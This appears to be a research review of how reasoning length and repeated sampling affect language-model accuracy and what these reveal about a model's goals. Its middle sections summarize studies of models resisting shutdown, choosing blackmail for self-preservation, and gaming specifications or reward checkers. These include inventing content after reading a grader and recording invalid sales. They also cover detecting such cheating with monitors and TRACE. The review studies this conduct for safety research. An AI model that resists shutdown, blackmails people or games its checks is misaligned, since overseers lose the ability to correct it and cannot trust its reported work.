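Most of the gain comes early, and accuracy falls slightly at the end. With 60 problems, each one counts for 1.7 percentage points, so the final drop is about one problem or less and is weak evidence by itself. On another set of mathematics problems, the best budget depended on difficulty, with accuracy peaking at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

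A small net change can hide many changes in individual answers. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which R1-32B reached a correct answer and later lost it. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried another approach and went wrong, and in the other 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had gone back to check its work, suggested that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198.

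To check whether the added "Wait" caused such reversals, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 runs in which R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy was 52.1% for runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for runs of 12,000 to 16,000, close to the 52.4% and 48.2% with forcing. They take this as confirmation that forcing didn't cause the reversals. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model chose the length of the unforced runs, and these tended to be on harder problems. Their accuracy could therefore fall with length even if further reasoning never did any harm.

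Pushing a model much further past its usual length can reduce accuracy more. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also used repeated "Wait" prompts. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average length rose from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens.

Another way to find lost answers is to let a model reason normally and then see what it answers from shorter portions of that reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this with five models that answer questions about images. They cut the reasoning off after each line in turn and forced an answer by adding a first-person sentence about suddenly having found it. On one set of questions, the model MM-Eureka scored 75.8% with no reasoning and 76.4% with its normal reasoning. If it could have stopped at the first cut that gave the correct answer, it would have scored 86.0%.

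No real system could use that stopping rule, since it requires knowing the correct answer. The rule also counts lucky guesses, and a model that wavers between two options has many chances to be right once. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing isn't the main explanation, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This supports their argument, although the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. Early-stopping rules that don't need the correct answer shortened the reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

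When a model loses an answer it had already found, the failure is hard to classify as a search error or an objective error. In the counting problem, the model found 220 and gave that answer at 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens the same weights produced 198, because the model was reading its own written doubts along with the question. Anyone with access to the weights could compute the probability of both answers after each line and find where 198 became more likely than 220. If that happened right after an inserted "Wait", the longer run's result would reflect the model's response to a hint as well as the effect of more reasoning.

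## Reasoning length as evidence about a model's goal

Some studies vary how long a model reasons to learn what goal it pursues as well as how accurate it is. Suppose an AI sales agent is one sale short of its quota. After brief reasoning it reports the shortfall, but after long reasoning it records an invalid sale. The agent may have ranked the quota above accurate records all along and needed the extra reasoning to work out which action would meet the quota. The longer reasoning may instead have changed the ranking, for example because the agent wrote several paragraphs about the deadline and then reread them. Or the agent may not have noticed during the brief reasoning that the sales software accepts invalid entries.

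| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More search reveals a fixed objective | Describe every option at both lengths and sample many different lines of reasoning | The choice changes with length, whatever the reasoning says |
| The written text shifts the objective | Keep the length the same and exchange the text | The choice follows the text |
| The model finds a new option | Describe the option at both lengths | Short and long runs now choose alike |

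More than one explanation can be true, since an agent with a fixed goal may discover a new way to achieve it. A text can also change the agent's choice without changing its goal, for instance by persuading it that nobody checks the records.

### Simple tasks that longer reasoning makes worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the first, they set the length by telling the model to use all of a stated token budget and adding a phrase such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high reasoning settings instead. In the second, they let the model choose the length. They mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each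 question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

Accuracy fell on three kinds of task: counting, prediction and logic puzzles. The counting questions are trivial. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it has. On the version with probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as more reasoning was imposed. When no length was imposed and the question contained five distractions, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions.

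In the prediction task, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from a description of the student's habits, including hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. In the real data, study time has the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. With no reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depend mainly on study time, so it would tend to predict a high grade for a student who studies nine hours a day but sleeps badly. As the reasoning budget grows, its predictions depend less on study time and more on sleep and stress, so that student's predicted grade would tend to fall. Across 500 students, the predictions became less accurate as the budget grew.

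The model can't have changed its answer because it found a new option, since the prompt lists all the habits at every budget. A fixed preference for weighing sleep heavily is also an unlikely explanation. When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt, Opus 4 relied on study time at every budget, and the loss of accuracy disappeared in almost every model. These examples gave the model facts about grades but no new goal. Most likely, the longer reasoning introduced plausible causes of bad grades, and the model then gave them too much weight. Inserting reasoning about these causes into short runs would test this directly.

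On the logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers when they chose the length themselves. When the budget was imposed, some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, became more accurate as it grew. Hägele and colleagues found a similar contrast. Gema and colleagues read some of the puzzle solutions and found that in the shortest ones the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it often tested one hypothesis after another to resolve a contradiction. Here too, the models may have written longer answers because they were having trouble with the problem.

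### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also tried 15 sets of questions that an earlier project wrote to test for risky tendencies. One set has 953 questions about survival. In a typical example, the developers tell the model that they have built a better assistant and will unplug the old one, and the model must say whether it is okay with this.

With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any wish to survive when it answered without reasoning, but with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them.

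Gema and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated. They also note that it was the only model whose acceptance fell consistently, and that most of the other question sets gave flat or noisy results. They conclude that such effects depend on the model and the task.

Extra reasoning may bring out preferences that short answers don't show. The question already named both answers, accepting being unplugged and objecting to it, so the model had no new option to find. But writing the reasoning could also have changed the answer without any earlier preference. A model that must fill thousands of tokens on how it feels about being unplugged will probably write about its feelings, and its answer then has to fit what it wrote. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could take reasoning of equal length from runs that ended in acceptance and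 runs that ended in objection, continue each many times from the same point, and check whether the answers depend on which reasoning the model was given.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on four other reasoning models. In their scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal an affair, apparently to protect itself. They removed one sentence from the model's reasoning, let the model write the rest again, and repeated this until the idea in that sentence stopped coming back. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed how the model acted, while removing sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. A stated wish to survive is therefore weak evidence that the wish drove the action, although a model could act on such a preference without writing it down.

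The same work also shows that replacement sentences should be generated by the model at the point in its reasoning where they are inserted. These had much larger effects on the decision than sentences written by hand or copied from another model or another run, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. The other sentences usually had small effects, so a tester who used them and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

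In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Reasoning text can thus carry an influence forward even when no single sentence reveals it.

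### Later tests of self-preservation and honesty

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend from Sonnet 4's in a newer study of self-preservation, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They show a model the test scores of a deployed system and of a slightly better replacement, and ask it whether to switch, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the replacement. They count a scenario as self-preservation if the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and switching in the second, although the scores are the same in both roles.

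| Model | Reasoning setting | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Normal reasoning | 41.6% |

Each model's weights stay the same, so this is a better comparison than one between a reasoning model and a separate model without reasoning. But a model does better on the test by being consistent, and longer reasoning may simply help it compare the scores carefully.

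Longer reasoning may also help a model detect that it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompt. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, but rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.7%, in the version without reasoning. The drop is only suggestive, because the reasoning version's rate without the added sentence had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. A better control would compare short and long reasoning on prompts that contain no sign of a test.

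Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to the Sonnet 4 model that Gema and colleagues tested, had a rate of only 3.5%. We can't tell from this whether Sonnet 4.5 shows the same trend with length as Sonnet 4, because the tests differ and Migliarini and colleagues didn't vary Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. When they compared real models by name, Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. They suggest that its low rate may partly reflect too much deference.

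*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer reasoning generally led models to recommend honesty over deception more often. The models were told to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences about dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work when telling the truth would mean losing a raise. The prompt stated both options, so again the models had no new options to find.

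Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the change. They gave another model the reasoning with the decision removed and asked it to predict the recommendation. It identified 97% of the honest cases but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance. That description is misleading, because a predictor that learned nothing from the text could label 97% of the honest cases correctly only by answering "honest" almost every time, and it would then get only about 3% of the deceptive cases right. The text therefore contains a good deal of information about the decision, though the predictor missed about half of the deceptive recommendations.

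Yuan and colleagues' experiments with small disturbances are more persuasive. They rephrased the dilemma, sampled the reasoning again or added random noise to the model's internal numbers. Each of these changes turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. They propose that honest answers are more stable, so writing any long passage tends to return the model to them. If so, longer reasoning could make answers more honest without involving more search or even a persuasive argument. The instruction to reason also made some answers honest before the model had written anything, so an experiment on length should use the same instruction at every length.

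### More reasoning and the use of loopholes

Specification gaming means scoring well through actions that the developers or users didn't intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where models can do this. In one, a model has to complete several tasks and save the results, but the file describing one of the tasks is empty. The program that checks the results looks only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

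Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made two comparisons, one of which measured the effect of reinforcement learning. In four pairs, they compared a model with a version of it that had further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning. The further-trained version gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% in the others.

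In the other comparison, the researchers varied the reasoning budget at run time, on finished models, although the abstract's term "RL reasoning budget" suggests that they varied it during training. They gave the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,480 or 16,000 tokens, and used the low and high settings for OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's weights therefore stayed the same, as a budget test requires, whereas they changed in the comparison before and after reinforcement learning.

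All six models gamed more often at the high budget than at the low one, but for three of them the margins of error overlap. The two Claude models also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with 16,000 tokens of it. Every model had at least one setting in which a larger budget reduced gaming. When a model had to meet a sales quota, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to record invalid sales but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so.

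If the models had a fixed willingness to exploit loopholes and more search revealed it, that would explain the rise between the low and high budgets. It wouldn't explain why the Claude models gamed so often with no reasoning. They evidently didn't need reasoning to find those exploits. For them, a little reasoning may make the intended action more attractive, and more reasoning may then help justify the exploit.

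Finding an exploit probably matters more in some settings than in others. In the task with the missing file, the model has to notice that the checking program ignores content. In one of the multiple-choice settings, the prompt states which wrong answer will score well. A useful control would be to describe the exploit in the prompt in every setting, at both budgets. If the difference between budgets disappeared, the extra reasoning would have mainly helped the model find the exploit. If the difference remained, the next step would be to swap reasoning between runs of the same length.

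The increase after reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. Before this training, the models often struggled to make progress in complicated settings, so some could not reach the exploit. Reinforcement learning could therefore have raised the rate by making them more capable, more willing, or both.

Models also don't always treat an exploit as forbidden. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the relevant exploit, gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit reason for the exploit in 72% of cases with visible reasoning. In a typical example, the model looks for precomputed summaries because reading them would be more efficient than searching large logs. The benchmark's researchers conclude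 that many models regard exploits as legitimate ways to solve a problem.

Even if reward-seeking increased greatly and reliably with reasoning length, the model's final goal would remain uncertain. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. A model may do this because it values approval, or because approval protects something else it values, such as not being modified. Either kind of model could exploit the same loophole after the same amount of reasoning.

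### Effort settings on newer models

A higher effort setting doesn't always produce much more reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared low and high effort in two models and found almost no difference in the number of tokens on arithmetic. On tasks with longer reasoning, the difference was larger but still modest. The researchers think the setting works mainly as an upper limit.

The effort setting can also shift an agent's work between reasoning and acting in its environment. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models and found that agents took more steps when reasoning was turned off. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but agents could still fail tasks they had solved at lower effort.

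*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high reasoning effort raised the overall scores of five out of six models, but all six became worse at handling conflict. In 66 matched pairs of runs, the model gave in only at high effort, while in 37 it gave in only at the default setting. More reasoning may have made these models more agreeable, or it may have produced better arguments for yielding.

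One of the six, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also did worse on 28 tasks that required it to take initiative. Its pass rate fell from 52% at the default setting to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens per run but used its tools 54 times instead of 89. Measured in tokens, its search grew even though it took fewer actions, so someone who recorded only the tokens might mistake a failure to look for a lack of interest in the problem.

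These newer studies support the finding that more reasoning can change behaviour in different directions. They don't repeat the specification gaming experiment, so they don't show whether its small average increase holds for newer models.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Models can exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looks like honest work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method meant to detect this. TRACE cuts off a finished piece of reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each, and measures how much reward those answers would earn. A model that solves the problem step by step should seldom earn the reward until near the end, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn it almost immediately.

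Suppose the experimenter samples five answers at each point and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average rewards might be:

| Reasoning kept | Model that solves the problem | Model that copies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. If straight lines join the points, the areas are

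0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275

0.25 × (0.6/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.95

Wang and colleagues compare each score with the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume the model wasn't using the loophole. If that average were 0.4, TRACE would flag the second model but not the first.

To test the method, the researchers trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the ID number was the correct answer. In others, the grader accepted any negative number. For programming, they either put the solution in the prompt or rewarded any program that contained the word "else". They identified copying by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model failed.

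They report that TRACE improved F1 by over 65% on mathematics compared with a 72-billion-parameter monitor, a model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating, and by over 30% on programming compared with a 32-billion-parameter monitor. F1 combines the share of cheating responses that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In one test of a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, so TRACE still made many mistakes there. The tested models were much smaller than the largest monitors, and detecting cheating became harder as the tested models got stronger.

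TRACE relies on the shortcut taking less work than the real task. Wang and colleagues made the shortcut harder by disguising the leaked answer as a calculation, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn the shortcut when it required more steps, but eventually earned almost the full reward in every version. A shortcut that takes more steps also earns the reward later in the reasoning, which should lower the TRACE score and make the shortcut harder to detect. Reading the reasoning can help in such cases, because the model usually has to write the calculation down.

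An honest model can also get a high score, for example when it finds the answer to an easy problem immediately and then writes a long justification. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this tendency on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold accordingly. They also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning.

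TRACE is quite informative about whether the written text led to the answer. In one example, the model wrote seemingly reasonable steps, reached a wrong intermediate result and switched to the leaked answer at the end. It already gave the leaked answer when forced to answer early, so the later steps can't have created its tendency to give it, and the model didn't need them to find the shortcut.

We still can't tell from the score whether the model has a general objective of earning reward or a narrow habit of copying the ID number, because training rewarded both. Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one doesn't distinguish them either, because a reward-seeking model would also copy the number if it couldn't tell that the number was wrong. A better test would be to tell the model that the ID is now random and leave a different loophole open. A model with only the copying habit should keep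 copying the ID or solve the problem, while a reward-seeking model should start using the new loophole once it finds it.

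## Drawing more samples: voting and picking the best

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time. An experimenter can draw one sample or a thousand and treat the number of samples as the search budget. This number is unusually easy to vary on its own because an extra sample leaves the weights, the prompt and the other samples unchanged, whereas longer reasoning adds text that the model then reads. However, the experimenter also needs a way to get a single answer from the samples, and the result of a budget test depends heavily on the method they choose.

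### Two verdicts on the same model

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, with 12, in 30% of samples. In 50% it gives one particular wrong answer, 15, and the remaining 20% are scattered over many other wrong answers. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

Coverage is the chance that at least one sample has the right answer. A perfect checker, such as a program that can test any proposed solution, finds the right answer whenever it is among the samples. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no checker and returns the most frequent answer.

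| Samples | Perfect checker returns 12 | Vote returns 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% |

(The figures for voting assume that no two scattered answers coincide and that a tied vote picks one of the leaders at random.)

Two testers can reach different diagnoses of the same model, even from the same samples. As the budget grows, the wrong answer goes away under the checker but becomes almost certain under the vote, so the tester who uses the checker records a search error and the one who uses the vote records an objective error.

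The vote settles on 15 because each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the vote's chance of being right goes to zero. How fast this happens depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote over K samples with A possible answers returns the most common one with probability at least

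1 − (A − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2)

Here the margin γ is 0.2. With ten possible answers, the bound guarantees that the vote returns 15 at least 99% of the time after 350 samples, though the vote reaches that rate after about 100. Because the bound depends on γ², halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

Voting therefore has its own objective, which is to find the final answer the model is most likely to reach by any line of reasoning. This works only if answers repeat. With the grammar corrections that Stahlberg and colleagues studied, a vote over whole sentences would often settle quickly, but in translation most samples would get only one vote.

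### Coverage and voting on real problems

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that the two selection rules can give very different results. When the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while accuracy with voting or a learned scorer rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

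Coverage also grows more slowly than the formula above suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves half of its problems 60% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 30%. Ten samples then give a coverage of about 50%, compared with 97% if it solved every problem 30% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average success rate always gives an upper bound on coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the gap for the same Llama model. The model solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would imply 96% coverage after ten samples, but actual coverage was 61%. It almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

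As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. Voting usually helps on a mixed set of problems, and *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with the number of samples, with a few exceptions. On hard problems, accuracy can fall. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models did worse with a vote over 64 samples than with a single sample on most of the hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems voting would help with.

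The total score can hide these opposite effects. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting "rescues", where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from "regressions", where it does the reverse. The same advice applies to a budget test, since drawing more samples may correct some choices and spoil others without changing the average.

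The experimenter also has to keep the sampling method fixed, because raising the temperature (which makes improbable tokens more likely) or using more varied prompts changes the probabilities themselves. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more varied attempts help a perfect checker as long as they give the right answer some chance of appearing. Voting benefits only if the right answer becomes the most common one.

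### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection draws N samples, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because it can only return an answer that appears among the N samples. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a certain plan, best-of-100 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of returning it, however highly the scorer rates it.

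Researchers usually measure how far the selected answers have moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each answer, averaged over the selected answers. Many papers gave this divergence for best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. With enough samples, a perfect checker in the example above almost always returns 12. The divergence over final answers can't exceed log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, but the formula gives 3.62 for 100 samples and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the same output hardly ever appears twice, as with long texts.

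Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the scorer is imperfect. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled pairs of answers using its "gold" scores and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked them against the gold scores.

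As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

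Sampling with a large N, like using a wide beam in machine translation, turns up overrated answers that a smaller search seldom finds. These are objective errors of the combined system of model and scorer.

### When a larger N does harm

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Under fairly general assumptions, they prove that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, whether it starts by rising or falling.

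Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain where the turn comes from. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct samples beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, selection helps at first. With enough samples, the luckiest wrong answer wins. The two highest scores draw level at roughly

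N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A tester who stopped at 100 samples would probably see harm in the first case and only improvement in the second, although both scorers have the same kind of flaw.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

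C/N + ε√N

Here C is larger when the model rarely produces the good responses, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's own responses. With more samples, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They also prove that the loss does grow in some cases, and they observed this on school mathematics, where accuracy eventually fell as N increased. Their alternative method limits how strongly high scores can affect the choice, so its guaranteed quality doesn't decline with more samples.

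The decline may also begin only at sample counts too large to be practical. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested best-of-N on image generation and found that accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at N = 32. On the hard prompts, it rose until about 120 samples and then levelled off. Accuracy declined on only one group of prompts, where it peaked at 20 samples and fell 0.6 points by 32.

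Checkers that simply accept or reject an answer impose a ceiling instead. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns a random accepted sample, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

With a checker that has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the model that is right 30% of the time succeeds 27% of the time with one sample and 61% with five, but no number of samples takes it past 66%. If the checker always accepts the common wrong answer, 15, success can't exceed 35%, even if it rejects every other wrong answer. Wrongly rejecting correct answers matters less, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out, because the system can keep sampling until the checker accepts one.

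Extra checking doesn't always help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one made almost no difference on those problems, but on the GPQA science questions it raised success by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

### Averaging reduces variance but not bias

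Another way to combine samples is to average them. Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on GPQA. They drew 320 samples per question, each giving a probability for every answer option, and averaged these probabilities over groups of E samples. They compared ten non-overlapping groups, so E could be at most 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

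The model that prefers 15 shows why. Let each sample put a probability of 1 on its own answer, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct list of probabilities, which has 1 for the answer 12 and 0 for everything else. Ignoring the tiny contribution of each scattered answer,

bias² = (1 − 0.3)² + 0.5² = 0.74

variance = (1 − 0.3² − 0.5²)/E = 0.66/E

Variance makes up 47% of the error with one sample and less than 3% with 32, but the average still favours the wrong answer, 15. Someone who saw only the averaged output would find a system that is consistently wrong, although the model gives the right answer in 30% of its runs. Because the consistency comes from the averaging, high bias in a combined system is poor evidence that the model itself consistently pursues a wrong goal.

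On this question, averaging keeps the right answer's 30% probability, but voting raises the chance of a wrong answer from 70% to nearly 100%.

Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over several attempts is impractical for an agent, because it usually can't return to the starting state to try again. A model can answer an exam question 32 times before anyone uses the result, but if an agent deletes a file on its first attempt, the file is missing on the second.

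### Search around the network

Voting over samples or picking the best one treats each complete run of the network as a candidate in a larger search. If the samples are independent, no information passes between runs, so one run can't finish a plan that an earlier run left incomplete. Drawing more samples therefore increases the budget of the outer search, but not the budget of any search the network has learned to do within a run.

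Each sample also carries any error the inner process makes. In the Sokoban network, the first path to connect suppresses the others. Even with many samples from the same position, the network would still favour the short path each time and would take a longer one only when chance produced the necessary moves. Finding a good solution this way wouldn't show that the network had planned it.

The outer search optimises the selector's objective, which may differ from any objective in the model. Suppose the sales agent that is one sale short of its quota records an invalid sale in 2% of its runs and reports the shortfall in the rest. If a program draws 100 samples and picks one that meets the quota if there is one, it will choose a run with an invalid sale about 87% of the time. A majority vote would almost always choose an honest report. The agent's 2% rate is the same in both cases, and neither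 result describes the agent's own goal.

Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-N outputs to train the model further. As with MuZero's search, this training builds some of the outer procedure's choices into the weights, so any later test measures a network that the selector's objective helped to shape.

### Consistency and reach

Repeated samples show directly whether an error is consistent. If the model gives 15 in half of its runs, something in the model or the question makes that answer likely. If its wrong answers are all different, probably no single wrong answer is especially likely, and a vote will often correct the errors.

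Reasoning can change this consistency. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 samples from models with fixed weights, switching only the reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This fits the slight increase in consistency that Hägele and colleagues saw in most models with larger reasoning budgets, though the two studies measure consistency differently. It also suggests why voting can't remove a reasoning model's remaining errors. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

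Samples also show whether the model can produce a better answer. On a problem with an open answer, one correct sample is enough to show this, provided someone can recognize it. On a four-option question, though, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94% of the time, so a correct sample is little evidence of ability. If 100 independent samples contain no correct answer, the model's chance of producing one is probably below 3% per sample, but a larger set may still contain one.

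A tester needs many problems as well as many samples to judge how widespread an error is. Bay and Yearick apply a formula from survey research in which n samples with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand samples are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Knowing that the model gives the correct answer, 12, in 30% of runs doesn't explain why it gives 15 more often. It may make the same mistake whenever it takes a certain shortcut, or it may find both answers and score 15 higher. We could investigate by showing the model both answers and asking it to choose, much as researchers gave Leela's value head the position after the winning move. If the model reliably picks 12, it can recognize an answer it often fails to produce, which suggests a search error. If it picks 15, the evidence is weaker, because judging a finished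 answer is a different task from finding one, and the model may score the answers differently when they appear together.
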